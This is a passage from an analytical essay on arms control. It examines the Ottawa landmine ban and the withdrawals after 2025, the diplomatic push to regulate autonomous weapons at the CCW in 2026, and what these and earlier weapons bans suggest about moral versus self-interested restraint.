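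Retired generals carried this argument to politicians. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, said he knew of no operational advantage from laying mines widely. The British general Sir Hugh Beach told a parliamentary committee that their effects were real but marginal, and "simply not worth the candle" beside the suffering they caused. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, published an open letter to President Clinton in favour of a ban. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for the letter. It also published a study by military historians at the Dupuy Institute and asked them for another. Lawrence (2021), in *Mark Perry (and Landmine Restrictions)*, recalls that the institute received a donation of about $10,000. Its historians recommended that the United States support a ban.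 They were more hesitant about mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and Lawrence quotes their view that a ban on these might have to depend on other major manufacturers joining it.

Serving commanders mostly disagreed with the retired ones. In July 1997 the American Joint Chiefs and regional commanders sent the Senate a joint letter opposing a ban. Retired officers can speak more freely, but they also won't have to defend a position without mines.

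Blagden's career suggests that moral and military judgements of the weapon influenced each other. He spent 34 years in the Royal Engineers and began clearing mines for humanitarian organisations in 1991. In a 2004 talk in Vilnius, hosted by Lithuania's foreign ministry, he said he had moved from teaching how useful mines were to advising people not to use them. *Anti-personnel Landmines* (Blagden, 2004) calls this "quite a conversion". He had seen what mines did to civilians before he asked whether they had ever worked. That helps explain why armies had not asked the question themselves, though it doesn't make his answer wrong.

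### The same arguments in different capitals

Canada and Belgium gave up little. Neither had a hostile neighbour, and both had stopped making mines before the campaign began to press them. Belgium had once been a large exporter, though, and the Canadian defence ministry resisted the ban at first. Roy and Friesen's research note shows that in October 1999, nearly two years after Canada signed, its defence researchers were still trying to work out what the army had lost and whether it needed a replacement. The Canadian government thus signed without waiting for a military review to find mines useless, which a simple realist account would not predict.

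Britain and France changed their positions when their governments changed. France had ended mine exports in 1993, but in 1996 it still claimed a right to use mines in cases of absolute necessity. Britain's Conservative government wanted to keep mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Left-wing parties won elections in Britain in May 1997 and in France a month later, and both new governments soon backed the treaty. Domestic politics and moral pressure explain the timing better than a revised estimate of military utility, because neither army had learned anything new about mines that spring. But the new governments could respond to that pressure at little military risk, because both countries had nuclear weapons and no enemy on their borders, and their armies expected to fight abroad, where mines would mostly be an obstacle to them.

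Angola and Cambodia are harder for realists to explain. Both were among the most heavily mined countries in the world and had armed opponents at home, yet they signed the treaty in December 1997. Price treats such signatures as evidence that the norm influenced states with serious security problems, but later events weaken this evidence. Angola's civil war resumed in 1998, and the government laid new mines although it had signed the treaty. It ratified in 2002, a few months after the war ended. Cambodia ratified in 1999, after the last Khmer Rouge forces had given up. Both governments also had an interest in foreign money for clearance. They knew from experience what mines do, and there is no reason to doubt that they wanted them gone, but they accepted a binding duty only after their wars had ended.

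The United States came closer to joining than any other state that refused. In 1994, Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines. At Oslo, American negotiators asked for a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea, where mines near the border were meant to slow a North Korean attack on Seoul. They also wanted to keep the antipersonnel mines that protect some antitank mines from removal by hand. The other delegations refused, partly because any state could have asked for an exception for a border of its own. Some American officers doubted the argument about Korea. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded troops there, thought an army relying on mines to hold the peninsula would be in serious trouble. Clinton nevertheless accepted the advice of his serving commanders.

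Russia, China and India all cited long land borders, and India had fought both Pakistan and China. India's armed forces were fairly restrained with mines, clearing them quickly after past wars and not using them against infiltrators on the Pakistani border in peacetime. India still wanted the option of using them, and its army laid mines along much of that border during a crisis with Pakistan in 2001–02.

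### Price and the realists

Price argues that the low estimate of mines' military value was largely a product of the campaign against them, and he rejects the view that states banned mines because they had little value. Armies had used mines for decades and continued to defend them, and their own experts had called them irreplaceable in 1994. Nothing happened on the battlefield between 1994 and 1997 to change this assessment. Instead, campaigners forced governments to examine their assumption that mines were useful, and to weigh that usefulness against civilian deaths that military planners had never counted. If low military value were enough to produce a ban, states would also have banned many other weapons of doubtful value that nobody has campaigned against.

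A realist can reply that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas stayed out. They include most of the countries that expected to fight a large land war and several of the biggest producers. Most of the European members were allied with the United States, which kept its mines. Rutherford, who favours Price's side, concedes that realism can explain why particular states did or didn't sign. He objects that it can't explain why governments were discussing mines in the first place, since a realist would not expect them to take up a cause brought by private organisations.

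Both accounts can be right, because they answer different questions. The campaign explains why a ban became possible in the 1990s and not in the 1970s, when the ICRC raised similar objections but obtained only weak rules. A state's need for mines largely explains whether it joined. Finland is the best test of whether moral pressure could overcome a real need, because it had a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and at that time belonged to no military alliance. It stayed out for over a decade, but in 2012, as one of the last European Union members outside the treaty, it joined despite the misgivings of many officers, and it destroyed about a million mines. Reputational pressure had led a state to give up weapons it had a real use for, although relations with Russia were much calmer then.

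### Restraint outside the treaty

The ban also affected states that never accepted it. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, while the 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor lists 12 non-members as producers. Legal trade almost stopped. Israel, India, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea said they would not export mines. A non-member that wanted to sell mines would have found few governments able to buy them, so exports may have fallen as much because of lost customers as because of the norm.

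The clearest example is the United States, which made no new antipersonnel mines after the treaty and used them only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the largest donor to mine clearance (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this restraint, which lasted through the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, against enemies who could not answer in kind. However, mines would have been of little use to American troops in those wars, because they moved constantly and had to live among civilians. Successive presidents tightened or loosened the policy, and in 2022 Joe Biden limited American use to Korea.

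The norm against antipersonnel mines does little to restrain governments that want mines and do not care about their reputation, such as those of Russia and Myanmar. Landmine Monitor reports that both have used mines extensively in recent years.

### Leaving the treaty

The first departure was from a related treaty, the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which Norway and others negotiated on the Ottawa model. Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that open in the air and scatter bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground much like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and left in March 2025. Its government said it needed every available means of defence against Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention. Lithuania's departure brought expressions of regret but no real penalty, and other governments may have concluded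 that they could leave without serious consequences. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) connects Lithuania's exit with the debate about mines that followed. It also calls the American decision in late 2024 to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine unprecedented.

In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention together, and Finland's prime minister proposed the same in April. A member can withdraw six months after giving notice.

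| State | Joined | Vote in parliament to leave (2025) | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

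All five said they were withdrawing because Russia, which had never joined the treaty, had invaded Ukraine and was using mines on a vast scale. They wanted to be able to use mines too if Russia attacked them. The fighting in Ukraine had also changed opinions about what mines could do. In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive that Western governments had trained and equipped. The ICRC's study had relied on examples like Kuwait, where the attacker had control of the air and plenty of breaching vehicles, both of which Ukraine lacked.

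Opponents of withdrawal again disputed the military case. Tollefsen and Evans (2025), in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, argue on behalf of the ICRC that new technology has made the weapon much less relevant. The European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* warns that mines can pin the defender to contaminated ground, and that delaying an attacker achieves nothing unless the defender can exploit the delay. Russia did exploit it in 2023, using artillery, helicopters and drones. But its defences also contained large numbers of antitank mines, which the treaty allows, so it's difficult to say how much the antipersonnel mines added. Blagden's panel had complained in 1996 that hardly anyone had studied this question.

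The timing of the withdrawals points clearly to self-interest. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the treaty in the years around their entry into NATO, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. They left within months of Finland and Poland, after all five governments had come to see the threat as greater and mines as more useful. The Finnish and Polish governments did not claim that mines harm civilians less than people had thought.

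### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine, a member since 2006, could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. The negotiators had foreseen that governments would be most tempted to leave in wartime. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. It argues that a state fighting an international war may suspend certain obligations, but Landmine Monitor rejects this position, according to Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). The same article mentions signs that Ukraine used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones, although the scale was unclear.

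Ukraine had stayed in the treaty through eleven years of conflict with Russia, including more than three years of full-scale invasion. If its restraint had depended only on reciprocity, it would have ended much earlier. But Ukraine seems to have begun using mines before it announced the suspension, and American deliveries of mines from late 2024 gave it a practical reason to resolve the legal question.

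The United States also changed its policy on 2 December 2025, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum rescinding Biden's restrictions. Abramson reports that the memorandum removed the geographical limits and let regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The treaty bans these mines too. American restraint had rested on presidential policy for almost three decades, so one official could end it without a vote in Congress or six months' notice.

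Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture antipersonnel mines again. This could help revive the legal trade in mines, because factories need orders and the trade's near disappearance depended on there being few sellers as well as few buyers.

### How the other members answered

The remaining members met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. Some delegations said they understood the security concerns of the departing states, while others denied that any military gain could justify the harm mines cause. In their final report, members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Members were firmer with Ukraine, which did not attend. They declared that the treaty does not allow a member to suspend it, but imposed no penalty and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. Many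 of these governments were supporting Ukraine against Russia, and would have found it hard to explain at home why they were punishing the victim of an invasion for how it defended itself.

The casualty figures for 2025 gave them another reason for concern. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 1,955 of them died (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Mørkt år for minerydding*, 2026), and about 84 per cent of all the casualties were civilians. The withdrawals did not cause this rise, since none took effect until the last days of the year. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, many of them people returning home after the fall of Assad. Clearance continued, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 115,000 antipersonnel mines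 were destroyed during 2025.

ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty still bound 162 countries in November 2026. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025, followed by Lebanon. The withdrawals did not lead to a general exit, but most of the 162 have no reason to expect a land invasion and give up almost nothing by staying. Six NATO members that border Russia or Belarus had joined the treaty, and five of them have left.

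The sixth is Norway, which has a border of about 200 kilometres with Russia in the far north. Its foreign minister regretted Finland's decision and argued that weakening the stigma would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines. Norway hosted the negotiations in 1997 and has paid for mine clearance ever since, so its identity and reputation are tied to the treaty in a way that Poland's are not. Its border is also short, and few people live near it. The comparison suggests that values can still affect a state's decision when the threat is moderate, but one country is weak evidence.

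Lebanon's decision is also hard to explain on a purely realist account, because it joined after a war with Israel, which has never accepted the ban. But Israeli mines had contaminated Lebanese land for decades, and Lebanon's army relies on foreign support and was probably not planning to stop an Israeli advance with minefields. Several African governments and Colombia have stayed in the treaty while fighting armed groups that lay mines. If their restraint depended on reciprocity, it should have ended. However, the ICRC's study found that mines are most useful to irregular fighters, so an army hunting them may lose little by going without mines.

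The states that left promised to go on respecting the law of war and protecting civilians, and Finland said it would use mines responsibly and only in a war. They did not say that the ban had been a mistake or that civilian deaths were acceptable. They also left openly, through the treaty's own procedure, when they could have stored mines in secret. Constructivists can take this as a sign that the norm survives, as they do when governments deny using gas, but the evidence here is weaker. Syria and Russia have denied using a weapon that they could not defend, whereas Finland and Poland defend theirs in public, and their parliaments agreed by large majorities. The humanitarian norm still affects how these governments talk about mines, and perhaps how they will mark and record them, but it no longer stops them from having mines.

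The withdrawing states have promised to use mines responsibly, as military experts did in 1994. The ICRC's panel found that armies had kept that promise only under demanding conditions, including a short war, a fairly static front, and enough time and money to maintain the minefields and clear them afterwards. Finland and Poland have professional staffs, good maps, and a strong reason to take care because they would be mining their own soil, but they would have to do so during a Russian invasion.

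## Autonomous weapons: a moral campaign against weapons that armies want

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because the pilot decides what to hit. Some autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Even an antipersonnel mine selects its target, using a very crude sensor. The guns and the Harpy have caused little public objection because their targets are machines. The present dispute is mainly about software that selects people as targets.

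In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the following April it joined other groups in launching the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Several of the founders had campaigned successfully against landmines. Armies can readily explain why they need autonomy, which they could not do for mines.

### The moral case

The campaign's central claim is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 memorandum to diplomats, argues that compassion and a sense of morality stop soldiers from killing people they have no right to kill, and that a machine has neither. Campaigners also object to how the machine treats its target, warning that remote weapons can reduce people "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*).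 A targeting program compares sensor readings with a stored profile, and whoever matches the profile may die without anyone having considered them as a person. This argument is strictly moral, since it would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers and never harmed the state that owned it.

Unlike the other arguments, the argument about responsibility depends on things going wrong. Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a wedding. The commander who launched it did not choose the guests as targets, the programmer did not foresee the wedding, and nobody can punish the drone. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, so there may be no one to convict. The public seems to share the intuition behind this argument, since survey respondents blame a drone's operator less as the drone becomes more autonomous. Governments that oppose a treaty reply that a commander is answerable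 for any weapon he chooses to use. That makes the commander formally responsible, but a court may still find it hard to convict him if he had good reason to trust the machine.

### The self-interested case

Supporters of a treaty also argue that autonomous weapons would make states less safe. Opposing machines could react to each other within seconds, so a misread signal might start a battle before any commander had decided to fight. Unreliable systems increase this danger and also threaten their own side. In 2003, largely automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Soldiers could have stopped the launches, but they had very little time and tended to trust the system.

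In July 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would spread and become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they would be cheap, need no rare materials and soon reach the black market. Meselson had made a similar argument against biological weapons in 1969. But a nuclear power lost little by giving up biological weapons, while an army that expects autonomous weapons to win battles would have to give up a real advantage to keep cheap copies from its enemies, who might also build their own from commercial drones.

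Governments that want a treaty use both kinds of argument. Austria, Brazil and Mexico appeal to human dignity, but the UN General Assembly resolution that Austria led in 2023 also warned of an arms race, miscalculation and weapons reaching armed groups. Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first state to call for a ban, has a more obvious strategic motive. Its moral objection may be sincere, but it has refused to give up antipersonnel mines, which its army uses. A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict its rival India more, because India is richer and likely to lead in the technology.

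### How the major powers answer

Governments that resist a treaty argue that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can save lives. They rarely say that machines ought to decide whom to kill. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States said that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate and giving commanders better information. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had gone further, arguing that a robot has no fear of death, so it need not shoot first when unsure, and that it would not take revenge. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. The United States would now largely leave controls to individual states acting within the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules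 on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting.

Russia makes the same claim about accuracy and adds that machines do not make mistakes out of tiredness or anger. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately and that went on learning by themselves. No army would want such a weapon, so China would have given up nothing by accepting the ban. India has called a treaty premature. In the early talks it worried that new rules might widen the technological gap between states, and that governments would go to war more readily if they expected fewer casualties of their own.

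The claim that autonomy makes war more humane resembles the defence of gas after the First World War and the American army's 1988 defence of blinding lasers. All three arguments came largely from people who wanted the weapon, which is a reason to suspect them but doesn't prove them wrong. A machine that can safely wait before firing might well spare a driver whom a frightened soldier would shoot. However, the claim assumes a careful army with well-tested equipment. Human Rights Watch worries more about leaders who would turn the weapons on their own people, because troops sometimes refuse such orders and machines would not. Armies publish too little about how their systems perform for outsiders to determine whether autonomy makes war more humane.

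### From informal talks to a review conference

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. After three years of informal meetings they set up a group of government experts, which agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let states continue without deciding whether they were drafting a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states declared in September 2025 that the Dutch chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported that view a year later.

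In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested finishing in 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and nine states abstained. In 2023 the United States had voted for a milder resolution, which India voted against.

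The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. A better measure is the campaign's own count, made halfway through the review conference, of 98 states that support a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) puts the figure at around 100.

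The reluctant states are mainly those that have the technology, as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes. Realists would expect this, but there are exceptions. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, and all three joined a coalition of 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, though Britain did not. Constructivists can argue that the moral campaign influenced these three even though they have the technology. But a government risks little by supporting negotiations that it expects Russia and the United States to block, so their support would be stronger evidence if a treaty were ready to sign.

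### The night of 20 November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The CCW's consensus rule gave each of its 128 members a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the majority's proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account gives the successive wordings in detail.

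The majority first sought a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By Thursday evening delegates had marked both "negotiate" and "protocol" as disputed. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. That night supporters fell back to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning they were willing to settle its legal status later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

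On 21 November the members agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus within two years, without deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold had reported in October that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The agreement sets a deadline but is much weaker than the majority wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that military powers had put up many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

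Reputational pressure may explain why Russia and the United States let the talks continue when either could have ended them, but it did not make them accept even the word "negotiate". Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996. States that support a treaty could then adopt one without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.

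### What armies are buying

Seven weeks before the conference, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He cited Ukraine, where both sides use drones in enormous numbers, and said in a speech that its lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, under a four-star officer. It describes the mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", meaning that cheap machines should destroy expensive ones (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

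Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. That is about 180 times the highest estimate for the whole American laser rifle programme, $275 million, before adjusting for inflation. If Congress refused the request, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was prepared to give up some traditional weapons. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quotes Michael asking how many such weapons "are we willing to sacrifice in place of low-cost autonomous weapons".

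Much of this spending on drones will buy machines that people steer, or that navigate by themselves but leave the decision to attack to a person. But the war in Ukraine has shown why armies also want machines that choose whom to kill. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can follow and strike a target by itself doesn't need the link. Software could also direct hundreds of drones, while one operator can control only a few. A rule that kept a person in charge of every attack would remove much of the advantage that armies are paying for.

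### What changes people's minds

Campaigners have cited public opposition as a legal argument. Under the Martens Clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed about 1,000 Americans to test whether the public objected to autonomous weapons. Some 55 per cent opposed them and 26 per cent supported them. She varied the wording between "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons" and concluded that people disliked the weapons, not just the frightening name. Opposition was stronger among members of the armed forces, reaching 73 per cent among those on active duty, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

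Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, objected that such surveys asked about the weapons without context. In one of his two experiments, respondents who were told that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more willing to see the United States do the same. In the other, people became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz later told an audience at Colgate University that once people hear that adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those moral qualms go away".

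Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had drawn his scenarios only from arguments in favour of the weapons. Horowitz denied this in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), saying that the scenarios concerned practical matters such as effectiveness and the safety of troops. Carpenter has a point about conscience, because a belief can be moral even if it weakens under pressure. But Horowitz's scenarios are more useful for predicting what voters would accept in a war, since a government that wanted the weapons would make the same arguments for them.

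Some of the revulsion may come from science-fiction films. Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, reminded some respondents of such films before asking for their views. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened the effect among those who had watched the most.

Other experiments have tried to separate moral objections from practical ones. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, suggest that opposition to an untried weapon may reflect doubts about whether it works as much as moral qualms. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested this on a large sample of Americans by varying what they were told about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on whether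 people thought the machine would make more mistakes than a weapon under human control. The study found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment that the same researchers ran with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

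These results are hard to reconcile with the reasons people give when pollsters ask them directly. In a 2021 Ipsos poll covering 28 countries, 61 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported them. About two thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line. People may sincerely hold the moral view and still be swayed more by evidence about errors, because they have already considered the moral argument, while the error rate is new to them. If so, campaigners who rely on accidents and misidentified targets take a risk, since engineers can reduce error rates and may eventually remove the objection.

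### Is the laser ban a precedent?

Human Rights Watch presented the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Its memorandum finds the same worries in both debates: public conscience, danger to civilians, the spread of the weapons, unclear law, and fear that a ban would obstruct legitimate technology. The parallel is strongest on the spread of the weapons. In 1991, experts at an ICRC meeting predicted that advanced countries would keep their lead in laser weapons for 20 or 30 years at most, and Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had such weapons. Any lead in cheap drones will probably be shorter.

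Within weeks, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied in Lawfare, a national security website, that the laser ban was a poor precedent, largely because armies saw little need for blinding lasers and were already using weapons with considerable autonomy. The memorandum acknowledges that lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might. It concludes that this makes a ban more urgent, which may be true, but armies are also less likely to accept a ban on a weapon that gives them a greater advantage.

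The comparison between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is weakest on whether a ban can spare legitimate technology. The laser protocol could spare the lasers that armies valued, because blinding people was a separate and less useful purpose. With autonomous weapons, armies most want the ability to find and attack a target without an operator, so an exemption that satisfied them would leave little for a treaty to prohibit. The conduct of India and China fits this explanation. India supported the laser protocol in 1995, arguing that deliberate blinding was already unlawful, and China praised it for banning an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. Both are investing in autonomy, and neither has taken so firm a position on it.

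Verification would also be harder than for blinding lasers, which are distinct devices that a manufacturer has to build and sell. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. A state that gave up autonomous weapons would have little way to know whether its enemies had done the same, and could lose a battle before it found out.

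## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the six older cases, at least some of those who had the technology accepted a limit on it, but no major military power has given up autonomous weapons. The table lists one change of position from each case. A question mark means the evidence is thin or historians disagree.

| Case | What holders stood to lose | What put it on the agenda | What preceded the change | Who made that argument | When restraint became costly |
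|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: US renounces retaliation in kind, 1991 | Little, given its other weapons | Moral: Iraq's gas attacks | Self-interested: low utility, fear of spread | American officials and officers (?) | No test of the 1991 promise; Syria broke the later treaty |
| Biological weapons: US renunciation, 1969 | Very little, by its own estimate | Reputational: protest, mostly about gas and Vietnam | Self-interested: low utility; fear of spread (?) | Government staff and scientific advisers; Meselson (?) | US restraint outlasted Soviet cheating, at low cost |
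| Recombinant DNA: pause in 1974, rules in 1975 | Time, discoveries and later profits | Moral: no right to impose risks on others | Moral for the pause; liability and outside control for the rules | Biologists, then lawyers | Rules loosened as fear fell and profits grew (?) |
| Nuclear weapons: test ban, 1963 | Little, since tests moved underground | Moral and self-interested: fallout | Self-interested: fear of war and of spread | American and Soviet leaders | The pause of 1958 collapsed in 1961; the treaty held |
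| Blinding lasers: US supports a ban, 1995 | A marginal weapon, ready for production | Moral: cruelty of deliberate blinding | Reputational, helped by low utility (?) | Campaigners, Congress, Pentagon civilians | No real test yet |
| Antipersonnel mines: Ottawa Convention, 1997 | Almost nothing for Canada, a real defence for Finland | Moral: civilian casualties | Moral and reputational, with a challenge to utility (?) | Campaigners, retired officers, friendly governments | Five members near Russia left; Ukraine suspended the treaty |
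| Autonomous weapons: no change by the main holders | A large and growing advantage | Moral: machines deciding to kill | None | Nobody yet | Holders have not accepted restraint |

Moral objections helped start the discussion in every case, including the 1969 case, in which Laird worried about other people's moral anger. They are much rarer among the arguments that immediately preceded a change. Some of the cases influenced later ones, so the seven are not independent tests. Campaigners against lasers appealed to the existing horror of gas, and veterans of the mine campaign helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons.

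### Three explanations

Perhaps states give up only what they do not need. The American think tank NIPP (2026) takes this view of hostile states, ridiculing the idea that they will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". The biological and laser cases fit the claim well. But it is worth testing only if we judge need before the decision, because anyone can say afterwards that a state can't have needed a weapon it gave up. Antipersonnel mines fit worst by that standard. Finland gave up its mines although many officers had misgivings, and went without them for more than a decade before it withdrew from the treaty banning them.

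Another possibility is that moral argument changes what states want. This would explain why Canada signed the mine ban before its army had worked out what it would lose, and why officers in 1940 objected to using gas even though an invasion was expected. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation worst. The moral case against them is at least as strong as the case against gas, but campaigners have been making it since 1945 without persuading any of the nine nuclear-armed states to disarm. Moral argument may have helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but the archives also show military reasons for not using them.

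A third explanation combines the other two, holding that moral argument raises the issue and self-interest determines how far holders will go. This fits the most entries in the table, partly because it is a weaker claim. It also becomes hard to refute if self-interest includes a government's wish to be well thought of. Recombinant DNA fits it worst of the seven cases. Moral concern raised the issue and also led to the strictest restraint, the pause of 1974, before anyone had threatened the biologists with lawsuits or legislation. Self-interest later helped persuade them to accept looser rules. This exception may have little bearing on governments, since a few dozen scientists who knew one another could act on a scruple more easily than a defence ministry can.

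### Two bans that rivals supported

Most of these cases are famous because people campaigned, which may make moral argument look more important than it is. Two older weapons, expanding bullets and bombs dropped from the air, help correct for this. Some governments supported banning each of them because they thought the weapon was useful to other states.

Britain developed the expanding bullet because its new small-bore rifle made neat wounds that often failed to stop a charging man. At The Hague in 1899, the other European powers condemned the bullet as inhumane. They also knew that a ban would mainly affect Britain, and British commentators complained that rivals were trying to deprive it of a useful weapon. Only the United States joined Britain in voting against the ban. The rivals' self-interest helped create the rule, and Britain accepted it by 1907 because of moral disapproval, which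 is roughly the reverse of what we would expect from the third explanation.

In 1899 Britain refused to ratify a ban on bombing from the air, but by 1907 fear for its naval supremacy had led it to back the ban, while the powers making progress in the air opposed extending it. Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, had urged the forces in 1899 to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because he thought better weapons could make up for a shortage of men. The delegates that year had limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable airships to make bombing more accurate. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on Ottoman forces in Libya.

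British fears were partly mistaken, because aircraft could also have strengthened the navy. Misjudging a weapon's usefulness can therefore lead a state to support a ban as easily as to oppose one. Britain was still pressing for limits on bombing at the League of Nations disarmament conference in the 1930s, though it wanted an exception for policing "outlying regions", meaning its colonies.

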